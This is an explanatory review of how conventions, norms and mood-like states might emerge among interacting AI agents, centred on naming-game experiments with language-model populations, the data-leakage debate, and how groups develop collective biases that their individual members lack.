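# Shared norms and affect-like dynamics among interacting AI agents

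## What would count as a shared norm or a collective mood among AI agents

AI agents are software systems that observe a situation, choose actions and respond to the results. Developers and researchers now run many of them together to bargain, set prices, write software or populate simulated social networks. A population of agents that interact repeatedly may come to behave in ways that nobody built into the individual agents. The agents might settle on a common rule and penalise those that break it, which would be a shared norm. Alarm in a few agents might also spread until the whole group negotiates more cautiously, which would be something like a collective mood.

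The terms "shared norm" and "collective mood" come from the study of people, and their usual meanings include assumptions about beliefs and feelings that may not apply to software. Experimenters therefore need definitions that let them test for a norm or mood by observing how agents behave.

### Two kinds of agent

Most of the experiments use either reinforcement learners or language-model agents, and the two pick up habits in different ways.

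A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the current state, picks an action, and gets back a new state and a number, the reward. Its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners share one environment, so each one's actions affect the others' rewards, and each has to adapt to partners that are still changing. A habit learned this way is stored in the weights until further training changes it.

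A language-model agent is built on a network trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict text. Ordinary code around the model assembles the prompt, calls the model, carries out the action it names and feeds back the result. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code a harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. While the agent runs, the model's weights mostly stay fixed and the text in its prompt changes. If the prompt records that recent partners all chose "blue", the model may start choosing blue too, which is called in-context learning. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to store a history and put it back into the prompt each time. If that history is deleted, the agent loses whatever it picked up from its partners.

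The two categories overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The distinction still matters for everything that follows, because a language model is trained on a vast written record of human customs, while a reinforcement learner that starts from random weights has no human customs to draw on.

### Habit, convention, norm

The account of convention in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis began with coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Neither cares which restaurant it is, so the problem has two equally good solutions.

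On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided at least all but one conform;
- everyone would have preferred conformity to some alternative regularity, had at least all but one been following that.

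All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions. The last condition on the list makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also have worked, whereas sleeping is not one because it has no workable alternative.

Common knowledge is a demanding requirement, and some philosophers reject it even for people. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports on the naming game, in which paired agents score points by picking the same name. Models that read the game's instructions took them to describe two players and no wider group, so those populations can hardly have had common knowledge of a population-wide convention. The paper defines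 a convention less strictly, as a pattern shared throughout a community that everyone expects in interactions allowing two or more equivalent actions. Experiments on machines need a similarly undemanding definition.

A social norm adds pressure to a shared habit. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives the example of a group whose members routinely avoid smoking. At first, no one would face disapproval for lighting a cigarette. Later, the members come to agree that smoking is wrong. They smoke as rarely as before, but they now expect each other to abstain, and the whole group blames the occasional smoker.

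Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to do so. Those others may also be prepared to sanction violations, but the definition does not require this, since some people comply simply because they find the expectation legitimate.

Norms also tend to require people to act against their self-interest, whereas conventions serve it. Bicchieri shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about the payoffs defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, exploiting the other third and being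 exploited last, so their best move is to match the other player. When both players follow the norm, the game becomes a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, instead of mutual defection alone.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, their own included, and so invites reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, that this need not happen, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever enforcing it. Such unenforced conventions seem unusual among people but may well be the norm among AI agents, since an agent can reproach another only if the set-up gives it some means to do so.

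### Checking for a norm without reading minds

Researchers cannot directly observe what one AI agent expects another to expect, so Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, leave beliefs out of their definition of a norm and propose three tests of behaviour. They test whether variation in the behaviour shrinks across the population, whether the regularity disappears when the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other, and whether repeated runs from similar starting conditions settle on different behaviours.

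Anagnou and Salge's examples show why one test isn't enough. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source, but the landscape explains this, so it isn't a shared norm. The same is true of agents that each learn the same best response to a fixed environment. High-frequency trading firms race each other for speed under social pressure, since no firm would pay for faster links without rivals. On the Chicago–New York route, a dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. But every market with the same trading rules ends up in the same race, so Anagnou and Salge don't count it as a norm either. They do count sharecropping terms. A survey of more than 300 villages in India found that landowners and labourers in the same village nearly all split the harvest on the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used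 different ones.

The second test needs a qualification, because people often keep following an internalised norm after enforcement stops. A regularity that persists after sanctions end still counts as a norm if the same community once used sanctions to uphold it.

A behavioural definition could easily miss some norms, because its tests look for a visible regularity. Bicchieri describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. A norm of reciprocity shaped their lives although they hardly ever complied with it. A behavioural definition still seems worth using for AI populations, because the alternative is to ask a language model about its expectations and trust the answer.

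People often call such norms and conventions "emergent", but the word should be used strictly. In the strict sense that Flint Ashery and colleagues use, coordination across a population is emergent when it arises from purely local interactions and incentives, with no central institution. Agreement isn't emergent in this sense if a developer gives every agent a bonus once the whole group agrees, or if a scoreboard keeps showing the agents what the majority is doing. It is emergent if the developer only rewards each pair for matching and the whole population ends up using one name. The result doesn't have to be surprising to count as emergent. Anagnou and Salge point out that earlier models had already predicted that rewards for matching produce conventions.

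### Emotion, mood and three tests

Researchers who study animals have long had to define emotion without asking their subjects how they feel. *Animal emotion* discusses one definition of it as an internal state of the nervous system that causes physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses. The definition also lists "subjective" responses, but in brackets, because some species may not have them. Two scales describe most such states. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from inactive to activated. Fear is unpleasant and activated, while calm is pleasant and inactive. The scales lose some information, since anger lands close to fear. Unlike a brief emotional reaction, a mood outlasts the event that caused it and influences later choices, often without being about anything in particular.

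For people, collective emotion generally means that many individuals share an emotional response to the same thing at about the same time, as a stadium crowd does after a late goal. Spectators may be reacting only to the goal, or they may also be catching excitement from the faces and voices around them, which psychologists call emotional contagion. In a real crowd, the goal and the contagion usually both contribute.

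A claim that AI agents share a mood should pass three tests. For example, one agent in a group of purchasing agents might read that a supplier has gone bankrupt.

**The state lasts beyond its trigger.** Once the supplier problem is over, the agents should still be more cautious than before. Testing this with language models takes some care, because the report of the problem may still be in the stored history, and an agent that rereads it every round is just reacting to it again. The experimenter has to delete the report and then check whether the agents stay cautious.

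**It changes behaviour on unrelated matters.** Stricter terms for other suppliers could be ordinary prudence. Harsher reviews of a colleague's computer code could not.

**The mood passes between agents.** If an agent never saw the bankruptcy report, dealing with one that did should leave it more cautious than an agent whose partner stayed calm. The messages must also not mention the bankruptcy, because otherwise the second agent has merely learned a fact.

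The first two tests have a basis in animal research. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four features of emotion proposed by the neuroscientists Anderson and Adolphs: persistence, generalisation, valence and intensity. Fruit flies show signs of the first two. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, most of the treatments, such as isolation, came before the behavioural test, so their effects must have lasted at least a short while. The same paper cites work in which flies that repeatedly won or lost fights later behaved differently when crossing gaps or exploring objects. A mood must also pass the third test to count as collective.

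Similar wording is not enough to pass any of these tests. Agents that read each other's messages readily copy phrases, and a run of worried-sounding posts may not change any decision. Anagnou and Salge warn of a parallel problem with norms, where a language-model agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. The tests therefore have to measure actions. They also don't show whether an agent feels anything. Animal researchers write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like", and *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that the suffix leaves open whether and how the animal consciously experiences the state. "Affect-like" leaves the same question open for machines, even when researchers find emotion vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular emotions.

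### Likeness and influence

Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, uses the example of umbrellas to distinguish behaviour that people merely have in common from behaviour that depends on what others do. People put up umbrellas when it rains and correctly expect others to do the same, but that expectation isn't why they do it. To test whether expectations affect a behaviour, an experimenter can tell one group how earlier participants behaved, tell a second group nothing, and compare their choices.

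Populations of AI agents are unusually prone to the umbrella problem because they often consist of copies of one model. Suppose each copy, asked alone, picks "blue" over "green" nine times in ten. Two copies with no contact will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a large group will appear to have a strong convention. Likewise, twenty copies that read the same alarming report may all turn cautious without any contagion.

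Shared training can also make agents alike in a subtler way. A model may follow a rule because people enforced that rule on each other and then wrote about it. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, meaning a behaviour that social pressure once maintained, but never among the agents that now display it. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that in open-ended simulations it is difficult to tell which patterns come from interaction between agents and which are retrieved from training. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised a similar objection to the naming game, suggesting that models may recognise the set-up and reproduce an outcome they already know. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that knowing the game doesn't let an agent predict which of several equivalent names will win. That is a good answer for arbitrary choices, but a much weaker defence of claims about agents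 that pay taxes or punish cheats, since human writing contains many examples of both.

Researchers can test each agent alone first and treat only the change after contact as possible influence. They can also cut the channel between agents and see whether the pattern survives. A third method is to repeat the run many times. If identical copies with identical prompts settle on "blue" in one run and "green" in the next, their similarity can't explain the difference. Chance in the early rounds can explain it only if later choices depend on earlier ones.

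Repeating a run is much less useful for identifying collective moods than shared norms. When several names are equally good, different runs can settle on different ones. But bad news makes nearly any agent more cautious, so every run will tend to end with cautious agents whether or not they affect each other. A claim of collective mood therefore depends heavily on the third test and on keeping at least some of the agents from seeing the news.

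## How pairs of agents settle a whole population on one convention

Researchers usually study how conventions form by running the naming game. Agents score only for matching their current partner and never see what the rest of the population is doing, so any group-wide agreement emerges from the pairwise interactions alone.

### The game step by step

In the version for language models, each interaction has four steps:

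1. The program that runs the game picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
3. The program compares the names. Both agents gain points if the names match, and both lose points if they don't.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds only the last few interactions, and drops the oldest one.

The program then picks another pair. An agent will probably have a different partner next time, but it brings its memory along.

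Agents need very little intelligence to settle on one convention. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that keep only a list of words. One agent speaks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has the word too, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. The agents don't record which words have worked best or reason about their partners.

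Such a population must eventually agree. Whatever state it is in, one agent could by chance speak the same word twice to each of the other N − 1 agents. A hearer that lacks the word learns it the first time, and the second time both agents drop all their other words. That sequence of 2(N − 1) interactions has some small probability p, so the chance that the population is still divided after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The proof gives no useful estimate of the speed, but in simulations the number of interactions grew as N^1.5. A population four times as large needed about eight times as many interactions, or twice as many per agent.

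### How a tie breaks

The names start out interchangeable, but the population settles on one of them. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules don't favor any name, so chance must give one a small lead in the early rounds, and some feedback must make that lead grow.

Suppose, as a simplified case of this feedback, that there are two names and each agent switches to whichever one most of its last five partners used. If 60% of agents currently use "blue", an agent that meets five random partners has a 68% chance of seeing mostly "blue". Once every agent has met five new partners, the share using "blue" is therefore about 68%. It rises to 81% after another five partners each, and to 95% after five more. If the two names start exactly tied, random pairing soon gives one of them a small lead.

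Pairs of agents can settle a whole population on one convention only because each agent remembers more than one partner. If each agent copied its latest partner after a mismatch, an agent that had played "blue" and one that had played "green" would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would stay the same. With a longer memory, an agent can learn which names are common in the population even though it meets only one partner at a time.

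Language-model agents seem to roughly follow a rule called fictitious play, in which an agent expects its next partner to choose as recent partners have chosen, and responds accordingly. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared this rule with reinforcement learning, in which an agent favours whichever choice has brought it the best rewards. Fictitious play was a better fit for the choices of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash at every memory length tested.

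People can also settle on a convention this way. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran the game with human participants, who looked at pictures of faces and proposed names for them. Participants earned money for giving the same name as their partner and received a penalty for giving a different one (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *the name game*, 2015). Earlier experiments had relied on central help, such as a reward for global agreement or information about the whole group. According to The Durango Herald, this was the first experiment to observe a convention emerging without such help in a population of almost 100.

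### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the people with language models. Each population had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The names were ten letters of the alphabet, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

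The prompt describes a "partnership game" of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and gives each player the goal of maximising its own points, but it doesn't mention a population. The agent's memory lists every past partner as "Player 2", so five different agents may look like one erratic partner.

Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every interaction, since otherwise agents could match by always taking the first one. They also tested the models on the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, although Llama 2 had trouble counting its own past choices. Agents that understood the rules didn't always cooperate. Some treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss so that their partner would lose too.

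In the early rounds most pairs failed to match, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly took over. Three of the four models had reached consensus by about population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines a population round as having as many interactions as there are agents. If Flint Ashery and colleagues used the same unit, 15 rounds is 360 interactions, or about 30 for each agent, since each interaction involves two agents. Different runs ended on different letters, but some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference when tested alone.

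The researchers also ran larger versions with Llama 3, in which populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds. In the simple word-list game, 200 agents would need nearly three times as many rounds as 24. But agents in that game can invent any number of words, and a short fixed list probably avoids most of those extra rounds.

Populations also converged when agents could choose from all 26 letters, but this is much weaker evidence. Agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly chose "A", and the populations settled on "A". As with identical copies that all prefer "blue", interaction may have added very little. The ten-letter list left out "A", but single Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still leaned towards certain letters on their first move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference, so their results are the cleanest evidence that interaction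 produced the agreement.

### Does the update rule make agreement trivial?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the result is much less interesting than it looks. One of their objections is that, after a match, a line of the code cuts an agent's inventory down to the matched word. This makes another match on that word more likely, so it is trivial that the model picks the word again.

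Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that this update rule is a standard part of the naming game. In their view the real puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to agree with each other. That is fair, but their original paper contains a more direct answer. They had measured what a Llama 3.1 agent does when it can choose freely between two letters, Q and M, after various histories:

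| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| A match on M | 99% |
| A match on Q | 0.3% |
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| A match on M, then it played M against Q | 16% |
| A match on Q, then it played Q against M | 94% |

On average, the agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match, though it was free to pick the other one, and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. The last two rows show that one success doesn't commit an agent to a letter for good. After a match and then a mismatch, it usually switched to its latest partner's letter.

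Even a rule that actually deletes words doesn't guarantee quick agreement. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) hard-coded the deletion and let the language model decide only whether to accept each word it heard. If it accepts, both agents delete every other word. Let π be the share of words already on its list that the listener accepts, and φ the share of unfamiliar words that it accepts. For two competing words in a large population, they derive that agreement grows when 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. If listeners never accept unfamiliar words, they have to accept familiar ones more than a third of the time for agreement to grow.

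Agreement can be very slow even above that threshold. At the least random output setting, agents running Phi-3 accepted about three quarters of familiar words, yet a population of 150 still had about seven words in use after 90,000 interactions. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because agents were asked whether to add the word to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already there. But the deletion rule applied throughout and didn't produce agreement by itself.

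Flint Ashery and colleagues have the stronger case in this part of the dispute, but Barrie and Törnberg are right that an agent repeating a choice that has just earned it 100 points is unsurprising.

### Do the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is data leakage, meaning that the models may know the outcome from their training data. An agent that reproduced a published result would behave just like one that worked out how to coordinate during the game, which is what they mean by "observationally equivalent".

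To test this, the researchers gave 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". They asked each model these questions ten times. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking by hand.

Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They did less well at predicting global convergence, although many managed it, and the question made this easier because its wording presupposed that the game would converge. GPT-4.1 didn't identify the set-up as the naming game, but it called it a pure coordination game and predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first match.

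In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 interpreted "globally" as referring to the two players. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the game was against a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. The more capable models added that a population would change the best strategy and the outcome, but still answered that the prompt described a single player. Most research on the naming game is about populations, so these answers don't look like recall of that research.

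The reply also argues that GPT-4.1's advice to lock in would have prevented convergence. Suppose one pair first matches on F and another on Q, and all four agents lock in. An F agent and a Q agent will then never match, because neither will change. With many such pairs, the population stays split. The real populations converged, so their agents can't have been locking in.

This rules out the literal version of the leakage explanation, but a looser version, in which the agents draw on textbook knowledge at every move, may well be true. GPT-4.1's advice was for a game with one fixed partner, where an agent that has matched has no reason to reconsider. An agent whose old choice keeps failing could easily work out from the same knowledge that it should switch.

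Both sides also rely heavily on models' answers to questions about a prompt, which may not reflect what drives their choices during play. Neither side included a history of past rounds with its questions. In the human experiment, several participants guessed partway through that they no longer had the same partner, and a language model could conceivably infer the same from a "Player 2" that keeps changing letters.

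### Recognising a game and agreeing as a group

A more informative test is whether models that recognise the game behave differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with 12 small open-weight models, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models formed conventions. Whether a model could name the experiment when asked separately didn't predict how it behaved in any of the study's games. Twelve models is a small sample, so this is only weak evidence against leakage.

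The same study found that small changes to the prompt could decide whether a convention formed at all. Agents running an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never formed one under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt gave them a self-interested personality. Agents running a small version of Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when the prompt described their personality in a sentence, but in none when it used a table. The game was the same each time, so the models' knowledge of how such games end can't have been enough to produce a convention.

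Bin Tareaf also found that some of the agreement came from showing every agent the names in the same order. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept full records for five of them, and in each, the first 20 interactions all matched on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own order, these five models took between 75 and 129 interactions but still settled on the same name. They evidently shared a preference for that name, but needed some coordination once the list order no longer helped. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order can't explain their result.

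Mehdizadeh and Hilbert provide the clearest evidence that recognising the game and reaching group-wide agreement are separate. They placed 16 agents on fixed networks in which each agent could meet only three neighbours. The agents chose from ten letters, and the payoffs were again +100 and −50. In 2,000 trials with an empty memory, the model showed no detectable preference among the letters. All the agents received the same rules, so they had the same chance to recognise the game.

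Only a minority of the 432 runs reached a single convention in the first few hundred interactions. On networks with tight clusters or long paths between agents, pairs eventually matched about 89% to 94% of the time, but different parts of the network often kept different letters. Agents that linked separate clusters did worst because their neighbours gave them conflicting signals. On better-mixed networks, agents that remembered only two interactions matched 99.6% of the time by the end and came much closer to a single convention.

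Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used the same model and rules throughout, so prior knowledge can't explain why some populations settled on one convention and others stayed divided. The outcome depended on which agents could meet and how much each one remembered. Although a model can recognise a coordination game from a single prompt, agreement across a population depends on a long series of meetings, and each agent sees only some of them.

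Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that these experiments can't show language models discovering that matching is a good idea. They would find a new game that no model could have read about more convincing, though they admit it would be hard to devise one that would also teach us something interesting about human behaviour. They are less convincing when they suggest that prior knowledge might account for the convention itself. They mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage. But if a room of economics students settled on a shared name, most people would still say they had formed a convention.

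### Is the shared letter a norm?

The shared letter has the main features of a convention. Anagnou and Salge go further and count it as a norm because it meets their three criteria: the population converges on a letter, agents can raise or lower each other's scores, and different runs settle on different letters. They say the third is only weakly met, since populations settle on some letters much more often than others.

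Flint Ashery and colleagues base their case for the second criterion on the design of the game. Testing it would require removing the points to see whether the agents still agree. If they converged just as well, the points wouldn't be what sustains the convention. That might happen. The researchers cite earlier work in which language models reached agreement without any incentive, although only in groups below a certain size.

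"Norm" seems too strong a word under Bicchieri's stricter definition. When an agent uses the wrong letter, the program automatically takes 50 points from both it and its partner, and no agent can choose to punish another for breaking the rule. Each agent also benefits from matching, so the game doesn't test whether an agent would follow a shared rule that went against its own interest.

The agents didn't bring their own motives either, since the prompt told them to maximise their points. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with a purchasing agent that is told only to "get a good deal" and also tries to help the supplier's agent. It isn't scored on either aim, so which one it acts on will depend largely on its training. The naming game doesn't show what rules a population of such agents would develop or enforce.

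## Why a group can favour what its members do not

If the agents in a naming game have no favourite name, each name should win about equally often. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game 40 times with each of four models, using populations of 24 agents and two names, Q and M. On their first move, with nothing in memory, agents showed no statistically significant preference for either name. But the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, and the Llama 2 populations did so in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations settled on M in 26 runs. That is weak evidence of a group preference by itself, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

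An individual bias is a preference that an agent shows on its first move. A collective bias is a population's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' initial preferences predict. The Llama populations had a strong collective bias towards M, although their members had almost no individual bias.

### Where the preference for M comes from

The researchers measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses in its first three interactions. In the first, it picked M with probability 0.508, which is consistent with no preference.

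By the second interaction, the agent remembers one round. It nearly always repeats its choice after a match and switches after a mismatch, so two of the four possible memories lead to M and two lead to Q. The average chance of M is 0.487, which is still statistically indistinguishable from an even choice and, if anything, leans towards Q.

In the third interaction, the average over the eight most likely memories is 0.563. The sample is large enough to rule out chance.

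Mirrored memories reveal the cause. Take any history and swap every Q for an M and every M for a Q. An agent that treated the letters alike would choose M after the original history exactly as often as it chose Q after the swapped one. The Llama 3.1 agent leans towards M in all four pairs:

| History | Chance of M | Same history with the letters swapped | Chance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 | Played Q against M, then M against Q | 0.451 |
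| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 0.936 | Matched on M, then played M against Q | 0.841 |
| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 1.000 | Played M against Q, then matched on Q | 0.996 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | Matched on Q twice | 0.989 |

Almost four fifths of the rise from 0.5 to 0.563 comes from agents that have just failed twice, having switched after the first failure. An agent that plays M and meets a Q, switches to Q, and then meets an M goes back to M 84.8% of the time. With M and Q swapped, the agent goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

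A 56% lean towards M can produce a unanimous result through the same feedback that turns a small early lead into a consensus. The agents' own lean towards M also adds to this feedback throughout the run. Flint Ashery and colleagues consider 0.563 a conservative figure, since some partners in a real run have already played more rounds and favour M more strongly.

### What the lean depends on

Llama 3 populations also showed collective biases when the names were random six-character strings instead of familiar letters, even though individual agents chose between the strings evenly. The biases also appeared when the researchers rewrote the prompt as a story or as bullet points. Their strength varied a lot. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which could easily happen by chance.

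One possible source of the lean is instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without it. With a pair of random strings, the chance of choosing one of them was 0.506 in the first interaction, 0.630 in the second and 0.592 in the third, so a lean can exist without instruction tuning. But this version was very bad at the game, repeating the less favoured string only 47% of the time after a match on it. It's unclear whether a population of such agents would ever reach agreement.

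In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues use collective bias as evidence against data leakage. Its strength and direction differ between models, so the models are unlikely to be reproducing an outcome they memorised. This is a good argument against models recalling which name wins, but a weaker one against a more general influence of training data. An agent's reaction to two failures in a row must come from its training somehow, and different models had different training.

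### Simulating very large groups

Experiments with a fixed population of 24 agents can't show how a group's size affects its choice. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. (Ariel Flint is the Flint Ashery of the earlier study.) They used four models, Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman" or "short" and "tall".

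Calling a language model for every move would be impractical in a large population. But with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers wrote the memory into the prompt and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. The researchers could therefore simulate populations of two to a million agents, according to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London.

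The shortcut seems to work well. In their preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the extracted probabilities with 1,000 ordinary answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memory states. The two differed significantly in only four states, and chance would produce about three. Simulated populations also closely matched populations of live models in the three cases they checked, although they had only 20 to 50 live runs at each size.

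A more important limitation is that the prompt made the model state its choice before its reason, so the table covers only agents that answer without first working through the history in writing. Agents that reason first might have different biases.

The method also helps explain collective bias. Every simulated agent uses the same table, so a researcher who knows how one agent reacts to all 1,365 memories can work out what a group will favour. Testing an agent on its first move misses the bias because this tests only the empty memory.

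### Biases amplified, created and reversed

Flint and colleagues ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times with 24 agents and found that interaction can change a bias in three ways.

Interaction can amplify a bias that individual agents already have. Single Llama agents lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and Llama populations settle on "Mexican" even more reliably than expected from that bias alone.

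Interaction can also create a bias. Individual GPT-4o agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but populations of them favour "African". The preference for M over Q arose in the same way.

A single Llama agent is more likely to choose "straight" than "gay" on its first move, but populations of 24 such agents converge on "gay".

Populations of different models can also reach opposite results from the same starting point. For "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical preferences in all four models, but Phi and QwQ populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Llama populations were the most extreme overall and almost always chose the same word from each pair, whereas GPT-4o populations of this size had only mild collective biases.

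The classic naming game, in which agents keep lists of words, can explain only how a group amplifies a bias its members already have. Researchers can add a bias by having an agent that knows both words pick one of them with a fixed probability. Neither word can have an advantage if that probability is 50%, while at 60% the same word always has it. A language-model agent's preference changes with its memory, so it can start neutral and lean one way later, or even start with one preference and develop the opposite one.

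This probably also explains why Llama populations reverse from "straight" to "gay" only when they have at least six agents. Each agent makes only its first choice with an empty memory. In a group of two, that choice matters a lot, because if both agents open with "straight" they match at once and are likely to keep choosing it. In a larger group, an agent that has matched on "straight" soon meets others with different experiences. Mixed memories become common, and the agents' reactions to them outweigh their opening preference.

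### Why chance matters less in a larger group

Larger populations are more predictable. When the options were "White" and "African", the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on "African" was 59.9% with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) offers a simple model of why this happens. Each agent has some probability of using each of two words. In each interaction, a speaker draws a word from its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. Even if every agent is equally likely to use either word, the speaker has to say one of them, so chance pushes the population away from an even split.

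Now suppose that speakers also have a small lean, which multiplies the odds of one word by e^h. Over a round of N interactions in a population of N agents, the lean pushes the population by an amount proportional to αh, however large the population is. The random pushes partly cancel out, and their variance is proportional to α²/N, so they shrink as the population grows. If the population starts evenly split, the probability that the favoured word wins is roughly:

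1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

For example, suppose h is 0.01 and α is 0.5. An undecided speaker then says the favoured word 50.25% of the time, a lean that almost no test of a single agent would detect. The favoured word wins about 54% of the time in a population of 8, 73% in a population of 50, and essentially every time in a population of 800. The lean starts to outweigh chance when the population reaches about α/h, which is 50 agents here.

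Tanaka also ran GPT-4o agents that could call an object "Dog" or "Cat". With 8 agents, the winning name varied from run to run, while populations of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". These agents received no points for matching, so the greater predictability of larger populations doesn't depend on the rewards in Flint's version of the game.

Tanaka's lean always favours the same word, however, so the formula can't produce a reversal. To explain reversals, Flint and colleagues describe a very large population by the fraction of agents in each memory state. If x_k is the fraction with memory k, it changes according to:

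dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave memory k when they interact and record something new, and the double sum covers agents that arrive at it. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then has memory k. The table of extracted word probabilities determines every P_k(i, j), so the equation requires no further assumptions about how agents think.

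The equation contains no randomness, because chance events average out in an infinitely large population. Every population starts with empty memories, so the equation always leads to the same result. This is why the largest simulated populations that reach consensus always choose the same word.

### Stable and unstable agreements

A population that fully agrees on either word could usually stay that way. Which word it settles on depends partly on whether small deviations from that agreement die out or grow. The preprint by Flint and colleagues gives a number for each word that is negative if deviations die out and positive if they grow.

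For Llama agents, the number is 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay". Even if nearly every agent started with a memory full of "straight", a few deviations would grow until the population abandoned the word. Agreement on "gay" is stable, so a large population settles on it whatever its members preferred at first. By Lewis's standard, agreement on "gay" is barely a convention, since agreeing on "straight" isn't really workable for these agents.

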